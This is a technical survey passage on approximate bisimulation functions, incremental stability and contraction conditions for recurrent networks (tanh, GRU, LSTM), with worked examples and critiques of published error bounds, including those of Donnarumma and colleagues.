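Systems with inputs need a different form of function. A quadratic V is zero when both states are zero, so two systems that start there would have to produce identical outputs under every input. Girard and Pappas instead use V = max(α, √(sᵀMs)), where α covers lasting differences caused by inputs. This has the same form as max(V, d/(1 − λ)). In their smallest example, a variable x decays towards 0 while an unknown input between 0 and 1 pushes it up, and the model's state z decays with no input. This gives V = max(|x − z|, 1). The constant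 1 can't be smaller, because a constant input of 1 drives x towards 1 while z goes to 0.

To compare a large linear network x⁺ = Ax + Bu with a smaller model z⁺ = Âz + B̂u, one can again measure the distance between x and Pz. After one step it obeys

x⁺ − Pz⁺ = A(x − Pz) + (AP − PÂ)z + (B − PB̂)u.

The survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues gives AP = PÂ as one of the conditions for a quadratic simulation function when there is no feedback. This condition removes the middle term, and it means that without inputs, a network state of the form Pz moves exactly as the model predicts. The remaining one-step error is (B − PB̂)u, the part of the input's effect that the model does not capture.

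The survey's conditions are easier to meet than those needed to explain a trained network, because they allow feedback. For every input to the reduced model, a designer can choose a different input to the original system, and this choice may depend on the original system's current state. Such feedback can make a system contract when it otherwise wouldn't. When we explain a trained network, both systems receive the task's inputs and we can't add feedback, so A itself has to contract.

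Samari, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification*, compute quadratic simulation functions without knowing the system's matrices, using two recorded trajectories that start from the same state. They reduced a linear system from 25 variables to 2 in 0.68 seconds. Their estimate of the solver's running time implies that doubling both the number of variables and the number of samples makes the calculation take about 90 times as long, and they suggest splitting systems with 100 variables into parts.

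One of their examples shows how loose a computed bound can be. They reduced a motor model from five variables to one and used the small model to design a controller meant to keep three of the motor's variables in intervals 0.4 to 0.5 wide. Their bound on the difference between the two systems was 0.73. Shrinking the intervals by that much at each end leaves nothing, so the bound alone can't prove that the variables stay inside the intervals. The direct evidence that they do comes from 30 simulated runs.

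### Polynomial systems and sums of squares

Quadratic functions are often too restrictive for nonlinear systems. If the dynamics and outputs of both systems are polynomial, one can look for V = √p, where p is a polynomial in x and z that is never less than the squared output difference and never increases as the systems evolve.

Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general. But a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative, and semidefinite programming can search for a way to write a polynomial as such a sum. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2005), therefore require two expressions to be sums of squares: p minus the squared output difference, and the rate at which p decreases along the flow. In discrete time without inputs, the second expression would be p(x, z) − p(F(x), G(z)). The user lists the terms that p may contain,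 and the semidefinite program finds their coefficients.

One example used a nonlinear system with three variables, starting with x₁ between −2 and 2, x₂ at 0, and x₃ between 4 and 6. The reduced model was the system's linearization at the origin, also with three variables. A template with only the squares of the six variables produced a useless bisimulation function. It had no terms that combine a variable with its counterpart in the other model, so it stayed large even when the two states matched. Its coefficients give an ε of about 10.4, although the initial outputs are no larger than about 6.

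For the next attempt, Girard and Pappas chose terms that vanish when x₁ and its counterpart are both 0 and the other variables match, because the two systems behave identically in that case. With ten such terms, the program found no solution. After they added x₁⁴, it found one with ε = 0.679.

The solution gave little weight to how well the model approximated x₁, so x₁ was dropped. With a two-variable linear model and a template of only four terms, ε fell to 0.590, which was small enough to prove the nonlinear system safe.

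The larger model is at least as accurate as the smaller one. If its extra variable starts at 0, that variable stays there and the two models have identical outputs, so a precision of 0.590 is possible for the larger model too. The search returned a looser function for the larger model. Comparing two reduced models by their computed ε can therefore rank them wrongly.

*Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Smith, Yin and Arcak, 2019) uses a similar search to find both a simulation function and a controller that makes the original system follow the smaller one. Applying the method to trained networks requires further steps because neither tanh nor ReLU is a polynomial.

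### When a search fails

The search failed with ten terms but succeeded with eleven, so the first failure didn't mean that the systems lacked a bisimulation function. An infeasible program shows only that no function built from that template satisfies the sum-of-squares conditions. A richer template might work, and some polynomials are never negative even though they aren't sums of squares. The survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues makes the same point about barrier certificates, which are functions of a single system's state whose level sets separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. If the search for a barrier certificate fails, the system may still be safe.

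For deterministic systems and a fixed pair of initial states, one input sequence that drives the outputs more than ε apart is enough to show that ε is impossible. Sampling may find such a sequence. If a search finds neither a bisimulation function nor a counterexample, whether ε is achievable remains open.

Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so even a successful search may return a matrix that does not satisfy the inequalities exactly. Samari, Nejati and Lavaei put the usual error at about 10⁻⁸ or less and consider it negligible because control strategies generally tolerate small perturbations. A strict proof, however, needs either a margin in the inequalities that is larger than the rounding error or an exact check of the returned matrix.

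### Connected systems

Large systems often consist of parts, and it is cheaper to find a function for each part than one for the whole. Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, shows when such functions combine. He compares two trajectories of the same continuous-time system, but the argument carries over to a network and a reduced model in discrete time. Suppose that two parts feed each other and that their functions satisfy

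V₁⁺ ≤ λ₁V₁ + γ₁V₂ + d₁ and V₂⁺ ≤ λ₂V₂ + γ₂V₁ + d₂.

The gain γ₁ measures how strongly an error in part 2 disturbs part 1, and γ₂ measures the reverse. The weighted sum α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ contracts if α₂γ₂ < α₁(1 − λ₁) and α₁γ₁ < α₂(1 − λ₂). Suitable positive weights exist exactly when

γ₁γ₂ < (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂).

Control engineers call this a small-gain condition: an error must shrink each time it travels around the loop. Girard's continuous-time version is γ₁γ₂ < r₁r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two functions decay.

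The more slowly the parts contract, the smaller the product of the coupling gains must be. It must stay below 0.25 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5, and below 0.01 if both are 0.9. Even when this condition holds, coupling makes the bound worse. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.9 and γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.05, the sum V₁ + V₂ contracts at a rate of 0.95, so the long-run bound is twice what it would be without coupling.

When influence runs in only one direction, as in a stacked recurrent network where each layer feeds the next, one of the gains is zero and the condition always holds. Errors still pass from each layer to the next. If the first layer's error is at most ε₁, the second layer's long-run error is at most (d₂ + γ₂ε₁)/(1 − λ₂). With λ₂ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.5, d₂ = 0.01 and ε₁ = 0.1, this bound is 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from the first layer's error.

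Researchers have also extended approximate bisimulation to connected systems with random behaviour. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) bounds the expected value of a power of the output difference. This is a weaker safety guarantee than a worst-case bound because it allows rare large differences.

### Directions that don't contract

A bisimulation function V must be at least as large as every later output difference. If a linear system has a growing direction that affects the output, even a tiny mismatch along that direction eventually makes the output difference larger than any given number, so V can't be finite for that pair of states. In their paper on constrained linear systems, Girard and Pappas let V be infinite for such pairs. Their V is finite only where the growing parts of the two systems match exactly, and there it bounds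 the output differences from the decaying parts. They proved that two linear systems are approximately bisimilar whenever their growing parts are exactly bisimilar.

A reduced model can closely match a network over one step and still drift far from it over many. Suppose the network multiplies a variable by 1.02 at each step and the reduced model multiplies it by 1.01. If both start at 1, they differ by 0.01 after one step, but after 100 steps the network is at about 7.2 and the model at about 2.7.

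In the 100-dimensional example of Girard and Pappas, the 6-dimensional model is the projection of the system onto its growing directions, so it reproduces the dynamics in those directions exactly and drops the rest. Because the dropped directions all decay, a quadratic V exists, and Girard and Pappas obtained one by solving a Lyapunov equation.

The safety proof required the 10-dimensional model, which reduced ε by also keeping the four slowest of the decaying directions. Trying the coarser model first added less than 1 second of computation.

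Their paper on constrained linear systems has a smaller example with the same outcome, this time with disturbances. The system had ten variables and four growing directions. A model with only those four directions could not show whether the system was safe, but a model that also included the two slowest-decaying directions proved that it was.

In a tanh network each component of the state stays between −1 and 1, so a finite V always exists, but its value may be as large as the width of the output range. Suppose the reduced model is an exact copy of the one-unit network x⁺ = tanh(2x) but starts on the opposite side of 0 from it. Then V must be at least about 1.9 at that pair of initial states, even if they differ by only one millionth.

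A change of coordinates can split a linear system into growing and decaying parts, but in a nonlinear network the growing directions generally vary from state to state and interact with the others. The simplest case is a network that contracts in every direction. Tabuada, Ames and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate Reduction of Dynamical Systems*, give hard bounds on the error from projecting a nonlinear system onto fewer dimensions, under conditions related to incremental stability. Whether a trained network contracts in every direction depends on its architecture and weights.

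## Incremental stability in trained networks

When two copies of a contracting network start in different states and receive the same inputs, their states approach each other until the starting difference no longer matters. Control engineers call this property incremental stability. It keeps the errors of a reduced model from building up and lets a finite model approximate a continuous system. Engineers who use recurrent networks to model machines have derived tests for incremental stability, based on a network's weights, for most common architectures. Many trained networks fail these tests, some only because the tests are too strict, and others because they store information permanently and so can't be incrementally stable.

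### Incremental stability and contraction

The definitions come from Angeli (2002), and Pola, Girard and Tabuada restate them in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*. For a network, let x_k and x′_k be the states after k steps from two different starting states under the same inputs. The network is incrementally stable if some function β satisfies

‖x_k − x′_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x′₀‖, k)

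for all starting states and all input sequences. β(r, k) increases with the starting distance r, equals zero when r is zero, and falls to zero as k grows.

Incremental input-to-state stability, the version for systems with inputs, also compares trajectories whose inputs differ. It adds a term γ(m) to the right-hand side, where m is the largest difference between the two inputs at any step and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. In the long run, a small change in the inputs can then cause only a small change in the state.

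Contraction implies both properties. If one step under the same input multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ < 1, then β(r, k) = λᵏr. If changing the input by m also moves the next state by at most Lm, the geometric series from the previous section gives γ(m) = Lm/(1 − λ).

Contraction can also be measured in a weighted norm ‖v‖_P = √(vᵀPv), where P is a positive definite matrix that can weight differences in some directions more heavily than in others. A network may contract in this norm even if Euclidean distances grow for a few steps. In Euclidean distance, β(r, k) = √(p_max/p_min) · λᵏr, where p_max and p_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. The factor √(p_max/p_min) allows for the temporary growth.

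Incremental stability is more general than contraction in a weighted norm. Angeli proved that, for continuous-time systems with a compact set of inputs, incremental stability is equivalent to the existence of a function V(x, x′) that is small exactly when the two states are close and that decreases along every pair of trajectories with the same input. The weighted distance ‖x − x′‖_P is the simplest candidate for V. Such a V, suitably scaled, is also a bisimulation function between the network and a copy of itself.

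### Finite models and the size of the grid

Pola, Girard and Tabuada used incremental stability to replace a continuous system with a symbolic model, a transition system in which each state stands for a whole neighbourhood of the original states. They observe the system every τ seconds and hold the input constant in between. The symbolic model's states are the points of a grid with spacing η, and its inputs are the points of a grid with spacing μ. From each grid point, it moves to a grid point within η/2 of where the real system would go. Distances are measured by the largest difference in any component. If the system is incrementally input-to-state stable and

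β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε,

then the sampled system and the symbolic model are approximately bisimilar with precision ε.

The proof uses the relation that contains every pair of states at most ε apart. During one sampling period, the difference between the paired states shrinks to at most β(ε, τ), rounding the input adds at most γ(μ), and rounding the state to the grid adds at most η/2. By the inequality, these terms sum to at most ε, so the new pair is also in the relation. For any ε, some values of τ, μ and η satisfy the inequality, and the model is finite if the states and inputs stay within bounded sets.

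For their example of a pendulum with friction, β(r, t) = 6.17e^(−2.08t) · r. Because of the factor 6.17, the bound on a difference starts above the difference's initial size, so τ must be at least 0.88 seconds for β(ε, τ) to fall below ε. With τ = 2 and ε = 0.25, they could use a grid spacing of 0.4, which gave only 25 states for angles and velocities between −1 and 1. The inputs needed a much finer spacing of 0.00015, which gave about 20,000 inputs.

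Pola, Girard and Tabuada also show that a one-variable system whose state grows as eᵗ has no symbolic model of this kind. There are uncountably many starting points, so a model with countably many states would have to pair one of its states with two of them. The trajectories from those two points move arbitrarily far apart, so no run of the model can stay within ε of both.

For a network that contracts with rate λ in the same norm and whose inputs need no rounding, such as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the inequality for a single step becomes

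η ≤ 2(1 − λ)ε.

This is the bound d/(1 − λ) again, with d = η/2 as the rounding error. Suppose every unit's state lies between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a grid of 10 levels per unit has spacing 0.2 and gives ε = 0.2. With λ = 0.9, the same grid gives ε = 1, which is useless. Reaching ε = 0.1 at this λ takes 100 levels per unit.

Even the coarse grid has too many cells to enumerate for a network of ordinary size. Ten levels on each of 100 units make 10¹⁰⁰ cells, and halving the spacing multiplies this number by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A model with three variables and 100 levels for each has only a million cells. A finite model of a trained network therefore has to start from a model with few dimensions, and its total error is at most the sum of the errors from the reduction and from the grid.

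### A matrix inequality for simple networks

To use any of this, one has to show that a particular network is incrementally stable. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, gave a test for networks of the form x⁺ = f(Ax + Bu), where f acts on each unit separately. When every unit is a tanh or ReLU unit, the network is incrementally input-to-state stable if there is a diagonal matrix P with positive entries such that

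AᵀPA < P.

For other nonlinearities, one first multiplies each row of A by the steepest slope of that unit's function. Linear units may share a full block of P.

For the main step of the proof, let v be the difference between two states that receive the same input. The inputs to unit i then differ by (Av)ᵢ, and its outputs differ by no more than that, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. Squaring the output differences, multiplying each by its weight pᵢ and adding over all units gives at most vᵀAᵀPAv, which is less than vᵀPv, so the weighted distance shrinks at every step. P has to be diagonal because the slope limit applies to each unit separately. Off-diagonal entries would add products of two units' differences, and those products can have either sign.

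Take two tanh units as an example:

x₁⁺ = tanh(0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + u)
x₂⁺ = tanh(0.5x₂ + u)

The matrix A has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is about 2.1, so ordinary distances can grow. With P = diag(1, p), the matrix AᵀPA − P has diagonal entries −0.75 and 4 − 0.75p, and both off-diagonal entries are 1. The network passes the test because this matrix is negative definite when 0.75(0.75p − 4) > 1, which holds for p above about 7.1.

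Choosing p = 16 gives a contraction rate of about 0.81, and ordinary distances after k steps are at most 4 · 0.81ᵏ times the starting distance. With p = 100, the rate improves to about 0.61, but the constant factor rises from 4 to 10. Near zero, a difference of 0.01 in x₂ roughly doubles in the first step, because x₂ strongly affects x₁, and then decays.

The matrix inequality covers more networks than earlier conditions based on norms. In an echo state network, the recurrent weights W are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the readout C. If a matrix H feeds the output back into the units, the older condition is ‖W + HC‖ < 1. D'Amico and colleagues proved that every echo state network that meets this condition also passes their test, and gave an example that passes even though the norm is 1.14. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based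 control*, survey conditions of this kind for several architectures. (They print a minus sign in the echo state condition, but substituting their output equation gives a plus.)

Another older condition replaces every weight by its absolute value, so it ignores how weights of different signs partly cancel. D'Amico and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-unit network whose matrix is close to a rotation combined with a slight shrinking. With absolute values, the largest eigenvalue is 1.225 and the older condition fails, but the network easily passes the new test.

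### Conditions for gated networks

Gates multiply one function of the state by another, so gated networks don't have the form f(Ax + Bu) and need conditions of their own. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) keeps part of each state component and replaces the rest:

x⁺ = z∘x + (1 − z)∘tanh(W_r u + U_r(f∘x) + b_r).

The symbol ∘ multiplies vectors component by component. The gates z and f are sigmoid functions of the input and the state, with values between 0 and 1. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, proved that a one-layer GRU is incrementally input-to-state stable, for inputs and starting states between −1 and 1, if

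‖U_r‖(¼‖U_f‖ + σ̄_f) + ¼ · (1 + φ̄_r)/(1 − σ̄_z) · ‖U_z‖ < 1.

U_f and U_z are the weights from the state to the two gates. The matrix norm used here is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. σ̄_f and σ̄_z are upper limits on the gate values, and φ̄_r is an upper limit on the tanh term. All three limits follow from the same kind of row sum. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. In a multilayer network, every layer has to meet the condition.

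A GRU with one unit, one input, no biases and all weights equal to 0.5 has σ̄_f = σ̄_z = 0.73 and φ̄_r = 0.76. The first term is 0.43 and the second is 0.82, so the sum is 1.25 and the condition fails. Reducing U_z alone to 0.2 lowers σ̄_z to 0.67 and the second term to 0.27, so the sum falls to 0.69 and the condition holds.

The original network is also incrementally stable. A direct bound on the slope of its update, over all states and inputs between −1 and 1, is below 0.99, so the network contracts. The condition doesn't establish this because it combines separate worst cases for each part, including combinations that can't occur at the same state and input.

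Larger networks make the problem worse. The factor 1/(1 − σ̄_z) equals 1 + eˢ, where s is the row sum for the gate z, so it grows exponentially with the weights. With 100 units and recurrent weights of size 0.05, each row sums to 5. If the input weight is still 0.5, the second term is about 600, even though positive and negative weights may largely cancel in practice.

An LSTM has two parts to its state, a cell state that stores information and a hidden state that the rest of the network sees. A forget gate determines how much of the cell state survives each step, an input gate how much new content enters it, and an output gate how much of it passes to the hidden state. In the survey by Bonassi and colleagues, the condition for incremental stability amounts to

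σ̄_o α < (1 − σ̄_f)(1 − ¼ tanh(c̄)‖U_o‖),

where σ̄_f and σ̄_o are the upper limits on the forget and output gates, U_o contains the output gate's recurrent weights, and c̄ is an upper limit on the cell state. The quantity α bounds how strongly a difference in the hidden state affects the next cell state.

The right-hand side is at most 1 − σ̄_f, so the condition is very strict for an LSTM with a long memory. Part of α is the upper limit on the input gate times ‖U_c‖, where U_c carries the hidden state into the new content. The upper limits on the input and output gates are at least 0.5 in this calculation. If the forget gate can reach 0.99, ‖U_c‖ must therefore be less than 0.04, so the hidden state can have almost no influence on what the cell stores.

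### Testing a trained network or training a stable one

The norm conditions take only a few matrix operations to check, so they can be tested on any trained network. Checking the matrix inequality requires solving a semidefinite program with one unknown weight for each nonlinear unit. Passing any of these tests proves that a network is incrementally stable, but a network that fails one may still be incrementally stable.

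Fixed-point analysis can settle some of the remaining cases. If the Jacobian at any fixed point has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude, the network isn't incrementally stable, because some nearby states move away from that point under the same input.

A penalty during training can make a network pass. In their GRU study, Bonassi and colleagues added a term to the loss that grows with the amount by which a layer violates the condition, and they did not stop training until every layer satisfied it. They modelled four connected water tanks with a three-layer GRU that had seven units per layer, and trained the same network without the penalty for comparison:

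| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand side of the condition minus 1 | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |
| Average fit on test sequences | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |

Enforcing stability barely reduced accuracy here, although training took longer. The exponential factor alone can produce values above 3,000, so the unpenalized network's value does not show that it is unstable. The tanks themselves also appeared incrementally stable in simulations from 2,000 random starting conditions and input sequences. Bonassi and colleagues warn in their survey that imposing the stability condition may give a poor model if the real system is not incrementally stable, for instance because it has an unstable equilibrium.

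Other approaches build stability into the learning problem or the architecture. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a convex learning problem with a matrix inequality on the weights as a hard constraint. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) studied a gated network whose state settles to an equilibrium when it receives no input. They proved that its state stays bounded for bounded inputs, but incremental stability still depended on the weights. The networks they trained without a penalty consistently violated their sufficient condition for incremental stability.

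De Carli and colleagues then removed the connections from the state to the gates. The update of one layer becomes

x⁺ = f(u)∘tanh(x) + (a term that depends only on u).

When two states receive the same input, the second term cancels from their difference, and the first multiplies that difference by at most the largest value of f. With bounded inputs this value is below 1, so the layer contracts whatever its weights. Deeper layers receive the states of earlier layers as inputs, so their gates again depend partly on the state. In tests on simulated physical systems, the modified network kept the modelling ability of standard architectures.

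These methods are useful to engineers who train their own networks. Someone who wants to explain an existing network has to rely on tests after training, because retraining would produce a different network.

### Weaker conditions from 2025

In several 2025 papers, researchers tried to make the tests less strict. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues improved the LSTM condition in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) by using tighter limits on the state. The older calculation allows each hidden component to be as large as 1, then derives limits on the gates, the cell state and finally the hidden state. This last limit is smaller than 1, so Yoshihara and colleagues put it back into the calculation and repeat the process. The result applies only to starting states within the smaller limits, which always include the usual LSTM starting state of zero.

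The stability condition requires a 2 × 2 matrix to have a spectral radius, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, below 1. Twenty rounds of the calculation lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average for 20 LSTMs with random weights, and all 20 then met the condition. The extra rounds tightened the estimates much less on LSTMs trained to predict the water level in a two-tank system. Results from random networks may therefore overstate the improvement.

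Yoshihara and colleagues also used the condition to derive a bound on recovery time, the number of steps after a disturbance until the output returns to within a chosen distance of its undisturbed course. The bound depends only on the weights. When they used a penalty to push the spectral radius further below 1, the two-tank networks recovered faster but predicted less accurately. They expect both the loss of accuracy and the looseness of the bound to become serious problems in tasks that depend on long-term memory.

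Another way to weaken a condition is to require it only in part of the state space. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) gives global and regional matrix inequalities for control loops that contain recurrent networks. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) includes a parameter for each unit that relaxes the design conditions but shrinks the region of stability. Restricting the region helps because a nonlinear function is easier to describe over a limited range. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 over all inputs, but it is at least 0.42 for inputs between −1 and 1. A regional guarantee is useful only if one can also show that trajectories stay in the region.

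In *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, Hilgert and Schwung (2025) modified a gated cell to fit the standard theory of linear systems with fixed nonlinear feedback, which provides less conservative stability tests. Ordinary gated cells don't fit this theory because they multiply gates by states. The modified cell predicted about as accurately as ordinary GRUs and LSTMs on a NASA benchmark. However, the paper proves that the control loop converges to an equilibrium, which is weaker than incremental stability. This result doesn't bound the distance between two trajectories under an arbitrary changing input, so it can't provide the λ that a bisimulation function needs.

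The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives an incremental small-gain test for loops that contain a feedforward network. The size of the test's matrix inequality depends on the width of the network's last layer but not on the number of layers. According to the paper, the test may be overly conservative because it uses only part of the structure that connects the network to the rest of the loop.

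*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) describes a method that trains a second neural network to serve as V. The method checks the required inequalities at sample points and uses limits on how fast the functions can change to cover the points in between. Every state and input must be close to a sample, so the number of samples grows with dimension as the symbolic model's grid does.

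### Why permanent memory rules it out

A network that stores information permanently is not incrementally stable, so better tests can't show that it is. Suppose that a network has two distinct fixed points a and b under the same constant input u, so that F(a, u) = a and F(b, u) = b. If one copy of the network starts at a, another starts at b, and both receive u at every step, then neither moves and the distance between them stays at ‖a − b‖. Incremental stability would require this distance to be at most β(‖a − b‖, k) for every k, which is impossible because β falls to zero as k grows and ‖a − b‖ is positive.

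The argument applies to any two fixed points, including the two stable ones that a network needs to store a yes or no, and to any two points on an exact line attractor. It also rules out a network that alternates between two states under a constant input, because two copies that start at opposite phases never converge.

A single tanh unit, x⁺ = tanh(wx + u), illustrates the conflict between incremental stability and memory. If |w| is below 1, the unit contracts with λ = |w|. If w is above 1 and u = 0, it has one stable fixed point on each side of zero and can store one bit. If w is below −1, it can alternate between a positive and a negative value. The test |w| < 1 is therefore almost exact for a single unit whose allowed inputs include zero, and any weight that gives permanent memory fails it because the unit is not incrementally stable.

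Bonassi and colleagues count a unique equilibrium under each constant input as a benefit of incremental stability, because a model's predictions then don't depend on its initial state. This helps when modelling a water tank, whose level eventually depends only on recent flows, but a network that must remember an instruction from the start of a trial would lose that instruction. The network of De Carli and colleagues always has this limitation, because no choice of weights gives it two fixed points under the same input.

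The proof of the symbolic-model theorem compares only states at most ε apart, and Pola, Girard and Tabuada note that stability for such pairs is enough. The conflict remains, because in the network x⁺ = tanh(2x), two states on opposite sides of 0 end up far apart however close they start. Guarantees for such a network have to apply separately to parts of the state space where trajectories converge toward each other.

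### Memory that fades slowly

A contracting network can still retain information for a limited time. At λ = 0.99, the difference between two states has a half-life of about 69 steps, but the error bound is as high as 100 times the one-step error. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the original difference remains.

The length of memory that a task needs therefore sets a limit on how good the error bound can be. Suppose that two states start a distance D apart and must still be at least s apart after T steps. A network that contracts with rate λ can do this only if λᵀD ≥ s. It follows that

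1/(1 − λ) ≥ T/ln(D/s),

so the factor that multiplies the one-step error grows in proportion to T.

For D = 2, s = 0.2 and T = 500, λ must be at least 0.9954 and the factor is at least about 218. If the outputs are the states, ε must be below 0.1 for the reduced model's output to show which of the two starting states the network had. The one-step error d must then be below about 0.0005 over all allowed states and inputs.

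The sentiment network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues would be harder still. Its time constant is about 1,000 tokens, so its contraction rate cannot be below about 0.999, and the bound multiplies the one-step error by about 1,000. With a one-step error of 0.001, the bound would allow an eventual error of 1.

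## Bounds computed between small recurrent networks

In *Dynamic network functional comparison via approximate-bisimulation*, Donnarumma, Murano and Prevete (2015) computed approximate-bisimulation bounds between pairs of recurrent networks. To their knowledge, nobody had applied bisimulation to nonlinear dynamic networks before. Their networks had one to three neurons, so a reader can check most of the bounds by hand.

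### The algorithm

The networks run in continuous time. In their examples, the state yᵢ of neuron i follows

dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼσ(yⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) is the sigmoid, wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, and Iᵢ is a constant input. The algorithm compares two such networks in four steps:

1. Choose the neurons whose states serve as outputs.
2. Replace σ in both networks with a polynomial.
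3. Choose a form for the bisimulation function V, and search for coefficients that satisfy the sum-of-squares conditions.
4. Take the largest value of V over the allowed pairs of initial states as the precision ε.

Step 2 is needed because the sum-of-squares search requires polynomial dynamics. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so each neuron's state stays in a finite range, and the polynomial has to be accurate only within that range. Donnarumma and colleagues fitted polynomials from −30 to 30. The mean error fell from 0.18 for a straight line to 0.063 for degree 7. Degree 8, which they used, did no better, because σ − ½ is an odd function and even powers don't help fit it. For V, they used the square root of a general quadratic in the states of both networks.

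### One neuron

In the first tests, one network had the weight −15 and the other a weight w₂ between −16 and −20. Neither had an input. Each network had a single fixed point (a state where dy/dt = 0) and converged to it from any starting state. Both networks started between −1 and 1, either in the same state or in different ones.

| w₂ | −16 | −17 | −18 | −19 | −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε for equal starts | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
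| ε for different starts | 2.73 | 3.14 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.63 |

Donnarumma and colleagues checked the equal-start bounds against 500 simulations of the original sigmoid networks for each w₂. The largest difference across the runs never exceeded ε at any moment. The bounds are loose but reasonable. For w₂ = −20 and equal starts, the states differ by at most about 0.3, a third of the computed bound of 0.92. For different starts, the largest difference is 2, which occurs at the beginning if one network starts at −1 and the other at 1.

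However, the search proves these bounds only for the polynomial networks. Donnarumma and colleagues left adding the polynomial's error to ε for future work, and that error is large. An ordinary least-squares fit of degree 8 on the same interval has a slope of about 0.086 at 0, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.25, and it is off by about 0.21 near ±2.4. For the weight −15, the sigmoid network settles at about −1.92 and the polynomial one at about −3.36, a difference of about 1.44. For −16, the difference is about 1.50. Precisions add up along a chain of models, so a bound for the sigmoid networks that passes through the polynomial ones would be at least 0.20 + 1.44 + 1.50, or about 3.1. The simulations suggest that 0.20 is also correct for the sigmoid networks, but they provide only sampled evidence, which the bound was meant to replace.

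(The fit also turns the wrong way outside its interval. With a weight of −15, the polynomial network runs off to infinity from a state such as 40. Anyone repeating the calculation would therefore have to restrict the sum-of-squares conditions to a bounded range.)

For one neuron, the polynomial is unnecessary. Let e = y₁ − y₂ be the difference between the networks with weights −15 and −16. It follows

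de/dt = −e − 15(σ(y₁) − σ(y₂)) + σ(y₂).

Both states stay between −1.97 and 1, where the slope of σ is at least 0.107, so the first two terms shrink e at a rate of at least 1 + 15 · 0.107 = 2.6. The last term comes from the extra weight and is at most σ(1) = 0.73. If the networks start in the same state, e never exceeds 0.73/2.6 = 0.28. This bound is the continuous-time counterpart of d/(1 − λ). The same calculation gives 1.51 for w₂ = −20. Both bounds are higher than the published ones, but they hold for the sigmoid networks themselves.

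Larger networks need a more general test for contraction. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions for contraction in several types of recurrent network, in continuous and discrete time. These conditions use the limits on the activation function's slope directly instead of a polynomial.

### Bounds wider than the range of the states

Donnarumma and colleagues next took two pairs of one-neuron networks from the region they describe as having three fixed points, two stable and one unstable. The networks in each pair again started between −1 and 1, possibly in different states.

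| Input I | Weights | Computed ε | Largest difference the range allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 6 and 7 | 22.76 | 7 |
| −5 | 10 and 11 | 32.26 | 11 |

The limits in the last column can be derived without a search. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, a state that starts between I and I + w stays there. For I = −2.5, both states therefore stay between −2.5 and 4.5 and can't differ by more than 7. For I = −5, they stay between −5 and 6 and can't differ by more than 11. The computed bounds are about three times as large as these limits. The simulations stayed within the computed bounds, but the bounds are vacuous because no simulation of these networks could have exceeded them.

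For the second pair, even the best possible bound would be of little use. If both networks start at −0.1, the one with weight 10 falls to −4.93 and the one with weight 11 rises to 5.97, because −0.1 lies between their unstable fixed points. States below a network's unstable fixed point fall and states above it rise, and this point is at 0 for weight 10 and at about −0.29 for weight 11. The true difference therefore reaches 10.9 even for equal starts, so ε can't be much below the limit of 11.

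The search did not account for this split because the polynomial removes it. The polynomial's slope at 0 is 0.086, which is too small to produce a second stable state even when multiplied by 11. The published V for this pair has its minimum at about y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 3.9, close to where the two polynomial networks settle. When the sigmoid networks start at −0.1 and move apart, V rises from about 16 to about 77. A bisimulation function must never increase, so V is not a bisimulation function for the sigmoid networks.

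Each network in the first pair has one fixed point, not three. With weight 6 and I = −2.5, the fixed point is at 3.28, and dy/dt is positive at every state below it. The derivative falls to 0.085 near −1.3, which creates a slow point, but the state still passes through it. With weight 7, the fixed point is at 4.42. Two stable states therefore can't explain why the bound of 22.76 is so loose.

### Two and three neurons

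The last tests compared a network with a copy of itself that received an extra constant input I at every neuron. The weights were random numbers between 0 and 1, and both networks started in the same state, with components between 0 and 1. Donnarumma and colleagues repeated each test 30 times and averaged the bounds. Two limits help to interpret the averages. Because the weights are positive, the extra input eventually raises every neuron by at least I, so with n neurons ε can't be below √n · I. No neuron's state can differ by more than n + I, so the difference between the networks' states can't exceed √n(n + I).

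| Neurons | Extra input I | Smallest possible ε | Average computed ε | Largest difference the range allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
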